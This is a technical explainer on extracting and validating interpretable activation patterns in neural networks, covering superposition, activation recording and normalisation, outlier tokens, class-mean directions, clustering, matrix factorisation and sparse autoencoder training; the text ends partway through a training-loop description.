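# Extracting interpretable activation patterns from neural network hidden layers and validating them

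## Hidden layers, activation patterns and how activations are recorded

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The layers in between, called hidden layers, hold their results as long lists of numbers. What the numbers mean depends on weights adjusted during training, not on a designer's choice. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, look for recurring patterns in these numbers that a person can put into words, such as "this text is in Korean". They record the numbers over many inputs, extract patterns, label them, then check whether the patterns are real and whether the network uses them. Most of this work now concerns language models. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each recorded list from a few of them.

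### What a hidden layer holds

A simple hidden layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a list of biases *b*, and passes each result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's output is then *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). Each entry of *h* is the output of one hidden unit, or neuron. The list *h* is the activation vector for that input, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

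A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an activation vector for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a main vector of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 of these vectors.

Nearly all language models are transformers, and a transformer offers several places to read. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the architecture in one line:

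*H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ(Norm(*H*ᵢ))

Here *H*ᵢ holds one running vector per token, Norm rescales each vector to a standard length, and *F*ᵢ is one block of the network. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP blocks, which work on each token separately. Each block reads the running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. A recording taken after a given block therefore contains the sum of everything the blocks have added up to that point.

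Each of the other sites holds activity from a single block. The attention output and the MLP output are what one attention block or one MLP block computes before the result is added to the residual stream. The MLP neurons are in an intermediate layer inside the MLP block, and this layer typically has three or four times as many entries as the residual stream.

The nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat neurons as natural units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis in principle, because rotating all its vectors, and the weights that read and write them to match, would change the coordinates without changing the network's behavior. It is therefore usually a mistake to look for meaning in a single entry of the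 residual stream, though a direction can still be meaningful.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to read a privileged basis is to collect the inputs that most excite a single neuron and look for what they share. This sometimes works well in image networks. Elhage and colleagues, for example, point to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. It often works poorly in language models, where a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it has several seemingly unrelated triggers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

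The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in full. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, few of which are active at once. A feature here is a variable that the network represents, whether or not any method has found it.

A layer with two neurons and three features is enough to show the mechanism. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this layout as a textbook case. Give the features A, B and C one direction each, all of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. The layer's vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read a feature back, take the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction. A direction gives 1 with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 with either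 of the others. If A lies along the first neuron's axis, the directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and the readouts for features at strength 1 are these:

| Active features | Activation vector | Readouts for A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

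When only one feature is active, the overlap produces only negative false readings, which the ReLU removes, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. When A and B are equally active, each reduces the other's reading to half its true strength. If B is much weaker than A, its reading can be lost entirely. At strengths of 1 and 0.4, for example, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets B's to zero. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and no method could distinguish that input from an empty one.

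Neither neuron in this layer represents a single feature. The first neuron's activation rises for feature A and falls for B and C, while the second's rises for B and falls for C. Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would see two units that each respond to several features, even though the layer has a distinct direction for each of the three features.

How well this arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, and the readout is exact on the rest. If each is active on 30% of inputs, that share rises to about a third. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks represented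 the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the networks kept more of them and let their directions overlap. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

These are toy networks with features that the experimenters built in, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron on its own is also weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap. Researchers still dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real neurons comes from superposition. Either way, the meaningful unit may be a direction across many neurons, which is why most extraction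 methods search for directions.

### Choosing what to record

Researchers first choose which layer to record. Activations in early layers stay close to the individual words, and those in the last layers are already turning into a prediction of the next token, so many studies use a middle layer. *Less is Enough* (2026) includes a small test of this choice on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sparse autoencoders trained at layer 16 reconstructed the activations better than those trained at a shallower layer, and they outperformed those trained at layer 24 on downstream tasks, by 3.46% in detecting toxic text. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model and a few tasks. Groups with enough computing power can record every layer instead, as the Qwen Team did in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for the residual stream of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models.

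The recording site also affects the result. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of the same layer captured different features. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) recorded all three sites throughout two of Google's Gemma 2 models and put imperfect reconstructions back into the running network. Errors in the residual stream harmed the network's predictions more than errors of similar relative size in the MLP or attention outputs. They think this is probably because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, while any single block adds only a small part of it.

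The choice of text also matters, because a pattern that the text never triggers cannot be recorded, and material that is common in the text accounts for much of the result. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 patterns from Gemma Scope and attributes the large number that concern programming to the mix of the training data. Researchers usually choose text similar to the network's own training data. For chat models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) started with autoencoders trained on such text and continued training them on real user prompts with replies that the models generated.

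The amount of text needed to train a sparse autoencoder depends on its purpose. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final quality on far less than the full amount, but individual patterns needed more text to stabilise. On Gemma-2-2B, the share with a strict one-to-one match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A researcher can therefore stop early if a decent overall reconstruction is enough, but needs more text to make claims about a particular pattern. The sampling method also mattered. Random samples of text generally favoured reconstruction, while samples picked for diversity often gave patterns that were easier to label.

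To record activations, the researcher runs the documents through the network and copies the vector at the chosen site for each token, without changing the network. Lieberum and colleagues discard the vectors for markers that open or close a text and for padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equal in length. They then shuffle the remaining vectors in buckets of about a million, because neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other and would unbalance the training batches. They suspect that a more thorough shuffle would add little, but they did not test this. At this scale, the vectors also take up a lot of storage.

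### Normalising the vectors

Raw activation vectors differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. McDougall and colleagues divide all vectors from one site by a single number so that their average squared length is 1. Training settings that work at one layer then tend to work at another. This scaling preserves the vectors' directions and relative lengths. They undo it after training.

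Subtracting the average vector, or centring, does change the geometry, and in some networks it decides whether extraction works at all. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical autoencoders on many networks and counted the dead latents. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a dead one never fires. They found almost none on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The cause is visible before training starts. A latent with weights *w* computes a score for each activation vector *x*, and the score splits into two parts around the average vector *μ*:

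*w*·*x* = *w*·*μ* + *w*·(*x* − *μ*)

Only the second part depends on the input. If one coordinate is near 1,000 on every input while the others vary by about 1, a latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate starts with a score of about +10 and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10 and never fires. Centring removes the constant part, and on AlphaFold3 it cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. For every language model in the comparison, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no dead latents, so centring matters most for networks that process proteins or images.

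Each token's vector can also be scaled to the same length. Without this scaling, long vectors tend to activate latents regardless of what the vectors contain. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard autoencoder with one that responds only to the angle between a vector and a direction. Some latents in the standard version had no counterpart in the other, and these fired 22 times more on the longest quarter of vectors than on the shortest, because they were measuring length rather than content. However, scaling each token separately discards any information carried by the length.

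### Outlier tokens

In many language models, a few tokens have vectors that are far larger than all the others. Sun and colleagues traced these massive activations through the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates, the residual stream carries them forward, and late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, they appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62, so a recording from a middle layer includes them at full size. The same tokens often receive a large share of the attention from other tokens, regardless of their meaning.

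Massive activations can dominate measures of variance because variance adds up squared distances. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models and found that in the middle layers a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of all variation in the residual stream. Reconstructions are usually scored by explained variance, the share of this variation they reproduce. If one direction holds 99% of the variation, a method that reproduces this direction correctly but misses a third of everything else still scores 99.7%. The result was similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. Centring the activations beforehand did not help, because it removes an offset shared by all tokens, whereas these outliers occur in only a few.

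The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token of each text, which works when the outliers are at that position. This reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Filtering vectors by length is more general. The Qwen Team discarded vectors of extreme length without giving a cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on the published Qwen-Scope autoencoders. Each removed only about 0.8% of the vectors in early and middle layers. Before filtering, the relative error outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall relative error. Afterwards, the two were nearly equal.

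Their preferred method keeps every token. It subtracts the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction, so the network still receives the signal that steers its attention. This seems the better choice when reconstructions will be put back into the network, because filtering removes the outliers from the dictionary's training data.

### Setting data aside

Any method flexible enough to find patterns can also fit chance features of its sample, so some of the recorded activations have to be held out from extraction. They should be split by document rather than by token, because two tokens from one page share most of their context. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using up to 500 million tokens for training and 65,536 each for calibration and validation, all from separate ranges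 of documents. Averages and scaling factors should also be computed from the training data alone. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an image network, computes the mean for centring from the training images only and uses that mean in every later test.

The data used for labeling patterns also needs to be split, because a description tested on the examples used to write it would look better than it is. Delisle and Tan wrote their descriptions from one set of articles, about 500,000 tokens, and tested them on another of equal size.

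### Three questions for validation

An extracted pattern is at first only a direction, a cluster centre or a group of neurons that a procedure returned. What we can claim about it depends on the answers to three questions.

To test whether a pattern recurs, a researcher repeats the extraction from a different random start and looks for the same direction. Delisle and Tan count two directions as the same when the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7. Reconstruction on held-out data tests whether the patterns together account for the activations, though variance should be interpreted cautiously because of outlier tokens.

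Someone should be able to use a pattern's label alone to predict where the pattern will be active in new text. A label can fail this test because it is badly written, or because the pattern has no meaning that a person could state.

To test whether a network's output depends on an activation pattern, researchers change the pattern while the network runs and check whether the output changes as the pattern's label implies. Reading the activations is not enough, because a layer may carry information that no later layer uses.

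Shi and colleagues distinguish more finely, between six levels of claim. The lowest requires only that some readout of the layer predicts a feature better than guessing without it. The highest requires that an explanation built from features correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. They stress that success at one level does not carry over to another. In GPT-2, for example, the autoencoder latents that seemed to matter most to the output usually did not recur when the autoencoder was trained again. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents by how much the network's predictions suffered when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, against about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Many of the top latents were jointly reconstructing the one dominant direction, each with some surplus that the others cancelled,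 so removing one left the others' contributions out of balance. Much of the damage therefore came from how the autoencoder had divided up the signal, and a second run divided it differently.

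## Finding patterns by averaging and clustering

Averaging is the simplest way to extract a pattern, and it needs no second network. If a researcher has examples of a concept, averaging their activation vectors gives a first estimate of the concept's pattern. If there are no labelled examples, clustering can group inputs with similar activations, and matrix factorisation can split each activation vector into recurring parts, but the researcher still has to work out what each group or part means.

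### The difference of class means

Suppose that some recorded answers are honest and others dishonest. Let μ⁺ be the average activation vector over the honest answers and μ⁻ the average over the dishonest ones. The pattern is the direction from one average to the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation vector *x* is the dot product θ·*x*. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels anything the two groups have in common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this makes paired data useful. If each honest answer is paired with a dishonest answer to the same question, the topic appears in both averages and cancels out.

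*Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that no direction does better than the difference between the two class averages when both classes spread symmetrically around the same line and the boundary between them is at right angles to it. The parts of the vectors that point away from the line cancel in each average, so both averages lie on the line. Their difference therefore points along the line, which is the shortest way across the boundary.

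Real classes are often less tidy. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, but examples scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. Scores along θ = (1, 1) then differ by 2 between the classes, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the classes overlap almost completely. Along the first coordinate alone, the averages are one standard deviation apart, about five times the separation along θ.

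Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adjusts its weights to separate the labelled examples, would give the noisy coordinate little weight. The difference of means can't do this because it depends only on the class centres, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Even so, the two methods sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared their directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between them was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

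The gap can be much larger, as when *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tried to steer an image generator towards the kuvasz, a breed of dog. A classifier recognised the breed in 6.2% of the images steered with a difference of means and 30.5% of those steered with a learned direction. Many of the difference-of-means images showed the same dog standing in profile. Fitting a classifier to the same examples is therefore a quick check on the averages. If the classifier's direction is far from θ, the averages are probably missing something about how the classes spread.

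More data won't remove a confound, a difference between the groups other than the one being studied. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tried to remove confounds from emotion vectors in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions that together covered half the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

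Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on separate documents and on prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose of a painkiller that someone had just taken. The vectors responded to how alarming the dose was. The researchers still expect that some confounds from the stories remain.

A method that produces a working direction for one concept may fail for another. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) built class-mean directions from yes-or-no questions and added them to the activations of a Gemma and a Llama model. The directions for "desert", "ocean" and "Bob" changed at least 11 of 12 answers about unrelated objects, such as a piano, from no to yes. The direction for prompt injection, text meant to override a model's instructions, changed none.

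### Population averaging

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) use population averaging when labels are known. This method also averages over labelled examples, but it keeps only the neurons that behave consistently. They start from what they call the Reflection Hypothesis, which holds that a network's activity mirrors regularities in its training data. Something that recurs in the data should therefore produce a recurring state in the network. They call such a state a chunk, after the psychological term for items that people group and remember as one unit.

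Take a layer with *d* neurons and *n* occurrences of a word, and let *h*ᵢ(*t*) be the activation of neuron *i* at occurrence *t*. The first step is to average each neuron over the occurrences:

*m*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σₜ *h*ᵢ(*t*)

The second is to keep the set *S* of neurons that stay within a chosen tolerance ε of their average:

*S* = { *i* : |*h*ᵢ(*t*) − *m*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *t* }

The third is to set a radius, which is the largest squared distance between any occurrence and the average, counting only the neurons in *S* and dividing by the size of the layer:

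*r* = maxₜ (1/*d*) Σ_{*i* in *S*} (*h*ᵢ(*t*) − *m*ᵢ)²

A new token counts as a match if its own distance, computed in the same way, is no more than *r*.

Here is the calculation for a layer of four neurons, three occurrences of the word "cheese" and a tolerance of 0.15:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
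| Third "cheese" | 1.1 | −0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Largest deviation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Kept? | yes | no | yes | yes |

The third occurrence is the furthest from the average. Its squared deviations on the kept neurons are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and dividing their sum, 0.02, by four neurons gives a radius of 0.005. A new token at (1.05, 2.0, 1.45, 0.1) has a distance of 0.00125, so it counts as "cheese". Its unusual value on neuron 2 doesn't affect the distance. A token at (0.2, −0.1, 1.5, 0.1) has a distance of 0.16, so it doesn't match.

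Neuron 4 shows the weakness of the tolerance rule. It passes perfectly, but it would also pass if its activation were 0.1 on every word, because the rule tests only whether a neuron is steady on "cheese". If all the kept neurons were constant across words in this way, every token would match the pattern. The only safeguard is the false-positive test, in which the researcher applies the finished pattern to tokens other than "cheese" and counts the matches.

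A difference of means removes such neurons. If the average vector over other words is (0.2, −0.1, 1.5, 0.1), subtracting it from the "cheese" average leaves (0.8, 0, 0, 0). Neuron 1 carries all the information, and neuron 3 is as uninformative as neuron 4. Population averaging has a different advantage because it discards neurons like neuron 2 that vary too much to be useful.

A working pattern has to match new occurrences of the word and reject other words. Matching the training occurrences is no evidence that it works, because the radius is set wide enough to include all of them. A loose tolerance admits more neurons and widens the radius, which tends to produce false matches, while a tight one misses new occurrences.

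### How well the averaged patterns held up

Wu and colleagues applied population averaging to single words in Llama-3-8B, then extended the test to the 100 most common English words and to language models with several other architectures. They found recurring states that corresponded to words across these networks. This test is fairly easy to pass because the vector at a token has to contain some information about which token it is, especially in early layers. A method that recovers the current word may therefore have found little more than the network's input.

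Their experiment on story schemas is a harder test of the method. A schema is a general plot that different stories can share, so no single word identifies it. They extracted the pattern from 20 stories that matched a schema and 13 control stories, then tested it on 18 matching stories and 15 controls. With so few test stories, one missed match changes the detection rate by nearly 6 percentage points. Even with no false positives among the 15 controls, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. Stories with the same plot may also share vocabulary, and testing a classifier that only counts words would show how much of the result this could explain.

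Wu and colleagues also found that writing a pattern's average values into its neurons could make the network produce the associated concept, and that setting those neurons to zero could inhibit it. These interventions are better evidence than detection that the network uses the pattern. Replacing the values is more informative than zeroing them, because it has to produce something specific. Zeroing also affects steady neurons like neuron 3 in the example, which stays near 1.5 on every word. Later layers always receive that value, so removing it could damage the output in general. To rule this out, one would zero the same number of other steady neurons and check that the network can still produce the concept.

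The tolerance rule selects individual coordinates, so it suits MLP neurons or the hidden units of a recurrent network better than the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

Wu and colleagues report an advantage for their approach over a sparse autoencoder, but the two methods had different information. Population averaging used labels for every occurrence of the target word, while the autoencoder trained without labels and had to cover everything in its text with one dictionary. Averaging was built for one word, so a better result on that word is unsurprising. The comparison supports using averaging when labels exist, but it doesn't show which approach finds better patterns when they don't. A more natural test would compare averaging with other methods that use the same labels, such as logistic regression, and the autoencoder with another method that uses none.

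### Chunks without labels

Wu and colleagues offer two such methods, one for small networks and one for large ones.

Discrete sequence chunking, a method for small networks, sorts each neuron's recorded values into a few clusters and gives each cluster a symbol, so the state of the whole layer at one moment becomes a string of symbols. It then merges strings that often occur together over time into longer units, which form a dictionary. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They trained the networks on artificial sequences in which the string ABCD recurred, so they knew what pattern the method should find. The hidden states reflected that pattern, and imposing the extracted chunks on the network changed its responses.

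The method can't scale far beyond ten neurons. With three levels each, ten neurons allow 59,049 possible strings, so common ones will recur in a modest recording. With the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama layer, hardly any string would occur twice. This failure is easy to detect because the dictionary keeps growing with the data and most of its entries have only one example.

Unsupervised chunk discovery drops the symbols and learns a dictionary of *K* vectors *c*₁ to *c*_K directly. For *N* recorded activation vectors, it minimises the average angle-based distance between each vector and its best match in the dictionary:

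*L* = (1/*N*) Σₜ [1 − maxₖ cos(*h*(*t*), *c*ₖ)]

The loss is zero when every activation vector points the same way as some dictionary entry, because their cosine is then 1. For each activation vector, training moves the entry with the highest cosine towards that vector. This is close to k-means, the standard clustering method that assigns each point to its nearest centre, except that it compares angles instead of distances. Wu and colleagues used a dictionary of 2,000 entries.

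It therefore shares the k-means limit of one entry per token. A token that is a verb, part of a quotation and in French can only go in whichever grouping fits best. An offset that all the vectors share can also hide the differences between them. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. A low loss on uncentred activations may thus mean only that every entry points towards the average. Entries that have no tokens, and entries whose tokens have nothing in common that a reader can name, are better warning signs than the loss.

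### Clustering whole layers

Grouping inputs by the state of a whole layer predates its use in language models. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, applied it to image classifiers because looking at the inputs that most activate one neuron misses combinations of neurons. They record a layer's activations and, for convolutional layers, average each unit's values over all positions in the image, so that an animal in the corner counts the same as one in the middle. They then divide each unit's values by the largest absolute value for that unit, which puts all units on the same scale and keeps zero at zero.

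The clustering uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Each cluster is a set of images that produce similar activations in the layer, and a person looks through them for a common theme. With about 12,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the process took around an hour per layer on the larger networks.

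One of their clusters, in a late layer of ResNet50 V2, consisted of images of people holding fish. Some of the output-layer clusters for fish species also contained only images of people holding fish. When they checked the training photographs of tench, almost all showed someone holding the fish. The network may have learned to recognize the person as well as the fish, and clustering revealed this possibility without anyone looking for it.

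Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on titles for unlabelled clusters. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the test was informal and used clusters chosen for the paper's figures. Bäuerle and colleagues also note that people can agree on a theme that isn't what the network responds to. Their clusters changed with the sample of images and with how they summarised each unit. In one early layer of Inception V3, photographs with artificial white backgrounds and photographs that merely contained white areas merged into one cluster when they used each unit's maximum instead of its average. Early layers gave fewer clusters, which were harder to interpret, perhaps because images that share a colour usually differ in something else that an early layer records.

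Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, brought clustering to language models at a much larger scale. They ran k-means on 4 million residual-stream vectors to get 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 starting centres, then refined the clusters on 100 million vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the refined model, each cluster *k* has a centre μₖ and ten directions, the columns of a matrix *W*ₖ, along which its members vary:

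*x* ≈ μₖ + *W*ₖ*z*

The short list *z* gives the position of *x* within its cluster. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose internal directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film genres. Concepts often spread over several clusters. Of 670 clusters examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

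The internal positions matter for only some tasks. On a benchmark that tests how well methods isolate a variable the network uses, the centres alone were enough to locate the continent, country or language associated with an entity. But when the variable was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy on Gemma fell from 80% to 39% without the internal directions. Plain clustering would therefore have found the subject of the text but missed the position of the correct answer, which the network also uses.

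Shafran and colleagues also steered the network's output by pushing activations towards cluster centres. This beat published sparse autoencoders in most settings and roughly doubled the median score on Gemma, although asking for the concept in the prompt worked better still. They also report that 96% of a typical reconstruction came from parts that judges could interpret, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. This gap deserves limited weight because the judges used different standards for the two methods. An autoencoder latent passed if its published description fitted the text, while a position inside a cluster passed if its neighbours shared a theme.

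### Splitting activations into parts

Factorisation removes the restriction to one cluster per input. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several methods for image networks solve the same problem under different constraints. Put the recorded activation vectors in the rows of a matrix *A* and look for two smaller matrices such that

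*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are the patterns, and each row of *U* gives the amount of every pattern in one input. K-means allows one pattern per input, with a coefficient of 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any coefficients but requires the patterns to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so it can only add patterns together.

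Suppose an image of a dog gives the activation vector (2, 0), a lawn gives (0, 2) and a dog on a lawn gives (2, 2). K-means with two clusters has to group the mixed image with one of the others. After centring, PCA gives (1, −1) as the direction of greatest variation, which contrasts dog with lawn and doesn't correspond to an object in any of the images. NMF with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs all three exactly and represents the third as a dog plus a lawn.

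Fel and colleagues compared the methods on three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of zero coefficients | Change between data subsets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs most accurately, which is guaranteed on the data it is fitted to, but it uses every pattern for every image, and its patterns change most when the data change. It can also miss a concept that is present in every example, such as a dog's head among pictures of dogs, because a constant feature adds no variance. In language models, the outlier tokens described earlier can add so much variance that they dominate its first component. NMF is slightly less accurate, but people tend to find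 its patterns easier to read, and Fel and colleagues consider it the best compromise.

The stability figures may make k-means and NMF look better than they are. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which criticises stability claims for a type of sparse autoencoder, warns that patterns near the data's average look stable by cosine distance regardless of what a method has learned. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so k-means centres and NMF patterns can share a large component. Comparing them after subtracting the average would be a fairer test.

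Plain NMF can't be used on negative activations, which most sites in a language model produce. Semi-NMF can, because it lets the patterns contain negative numbers while keeping the amounts non-negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used it on the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. They kept only the largest entries of each pattern, so each is a small group of neurons that fire together. More than three quarters of the patterns responded more strongly to new sentences about their labelled concept than to neutral ones. The patterns did about as well on this test as large published autoencoders, and better than an autoencoder with the same number of patterns and the same training text.

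In steering tests, the semi-NMF patterns beat the autoencoders at every layer and often matched or beat a difference of means computed from 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. Shafran, Geiger and Geva think averaging suffers because the sentences also contain other concepts. They think this is a particular problem in early layers, where token vectors contain little context and have less in common. But the main comparison was between 100 semi-NMF patterns and 100 random latents from much larger autoencoder dictionaries. A method with only 100 patterns will mostly capture broad, common regularities, which may be easier to steer with.

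Their seven patterns for the days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. K-means could not have found this structure, because it would have put the days either all in one cluster or each in its own.

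They tested fewer than 500 patterns per layer, and factorisation has the least evidence at larger scales. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, semi-NMF can compete with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but systematic large comparisons are scarce. Part of the reason is that the usual algorithms for k-means, PCA and NMF can't train on one small batch of data after another, whereas sparse autoencoders can, as *Archetypal SAE* (2025) notes. This hardly matters for a few hundred patterns in one layer, but it is a strong reason to train a dictionary instead when there are tens of thousands of patterns and hundreds of millions of tokens. K-means and NMF are still common baselines for image networks, for example in *SCoCCA* (2026).

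## Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each activation vector as a sum of patterns in different amounts, as matrix factorisation does. It also has an encoder, which calculates the amount of every pattern in a new vector in a single step.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Most current designs are variations on the one that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). For an activation vector *x*, the encoder gives each latent *i* a number, its code:

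*z*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·(*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the latent's list of encoder weights, *c*ᵢ is its bias, and *b* is an offset that the SAE subtracts from every vector. The latent fires when its code is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction *d*ᵢ by its code and adds up the results:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the average of this loss over the recorded vectors:

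*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the codes multiplied by a constant λ. Without a penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could rebuild its input with hundreds of latents active, and the individual latents might not mean anything. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

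The penalty doesn't work if training can lower it just by rescaling. Training could halve every code and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every direction's length at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent it by multiplying each code in the penalty by the length of its direction.

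Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods for finding a sparse combination of directions, but settled on the SAE partly because it scales to large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the network itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the features it extracts should be closer to those the network can use.

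### The training loop

McDougall and colleagues give a complete recipe for Gemma Scope 2. They start with random decoder directions of length 1, copy them into the encoder as its first weights, and set all biases to zero. Each training step then goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 shuffled activation vectors and subtract the offset *b*.
2. Run the encoder to get the codes and the decoder to get the reconstructions.
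3. Calculate the loss, averaged over the batch.
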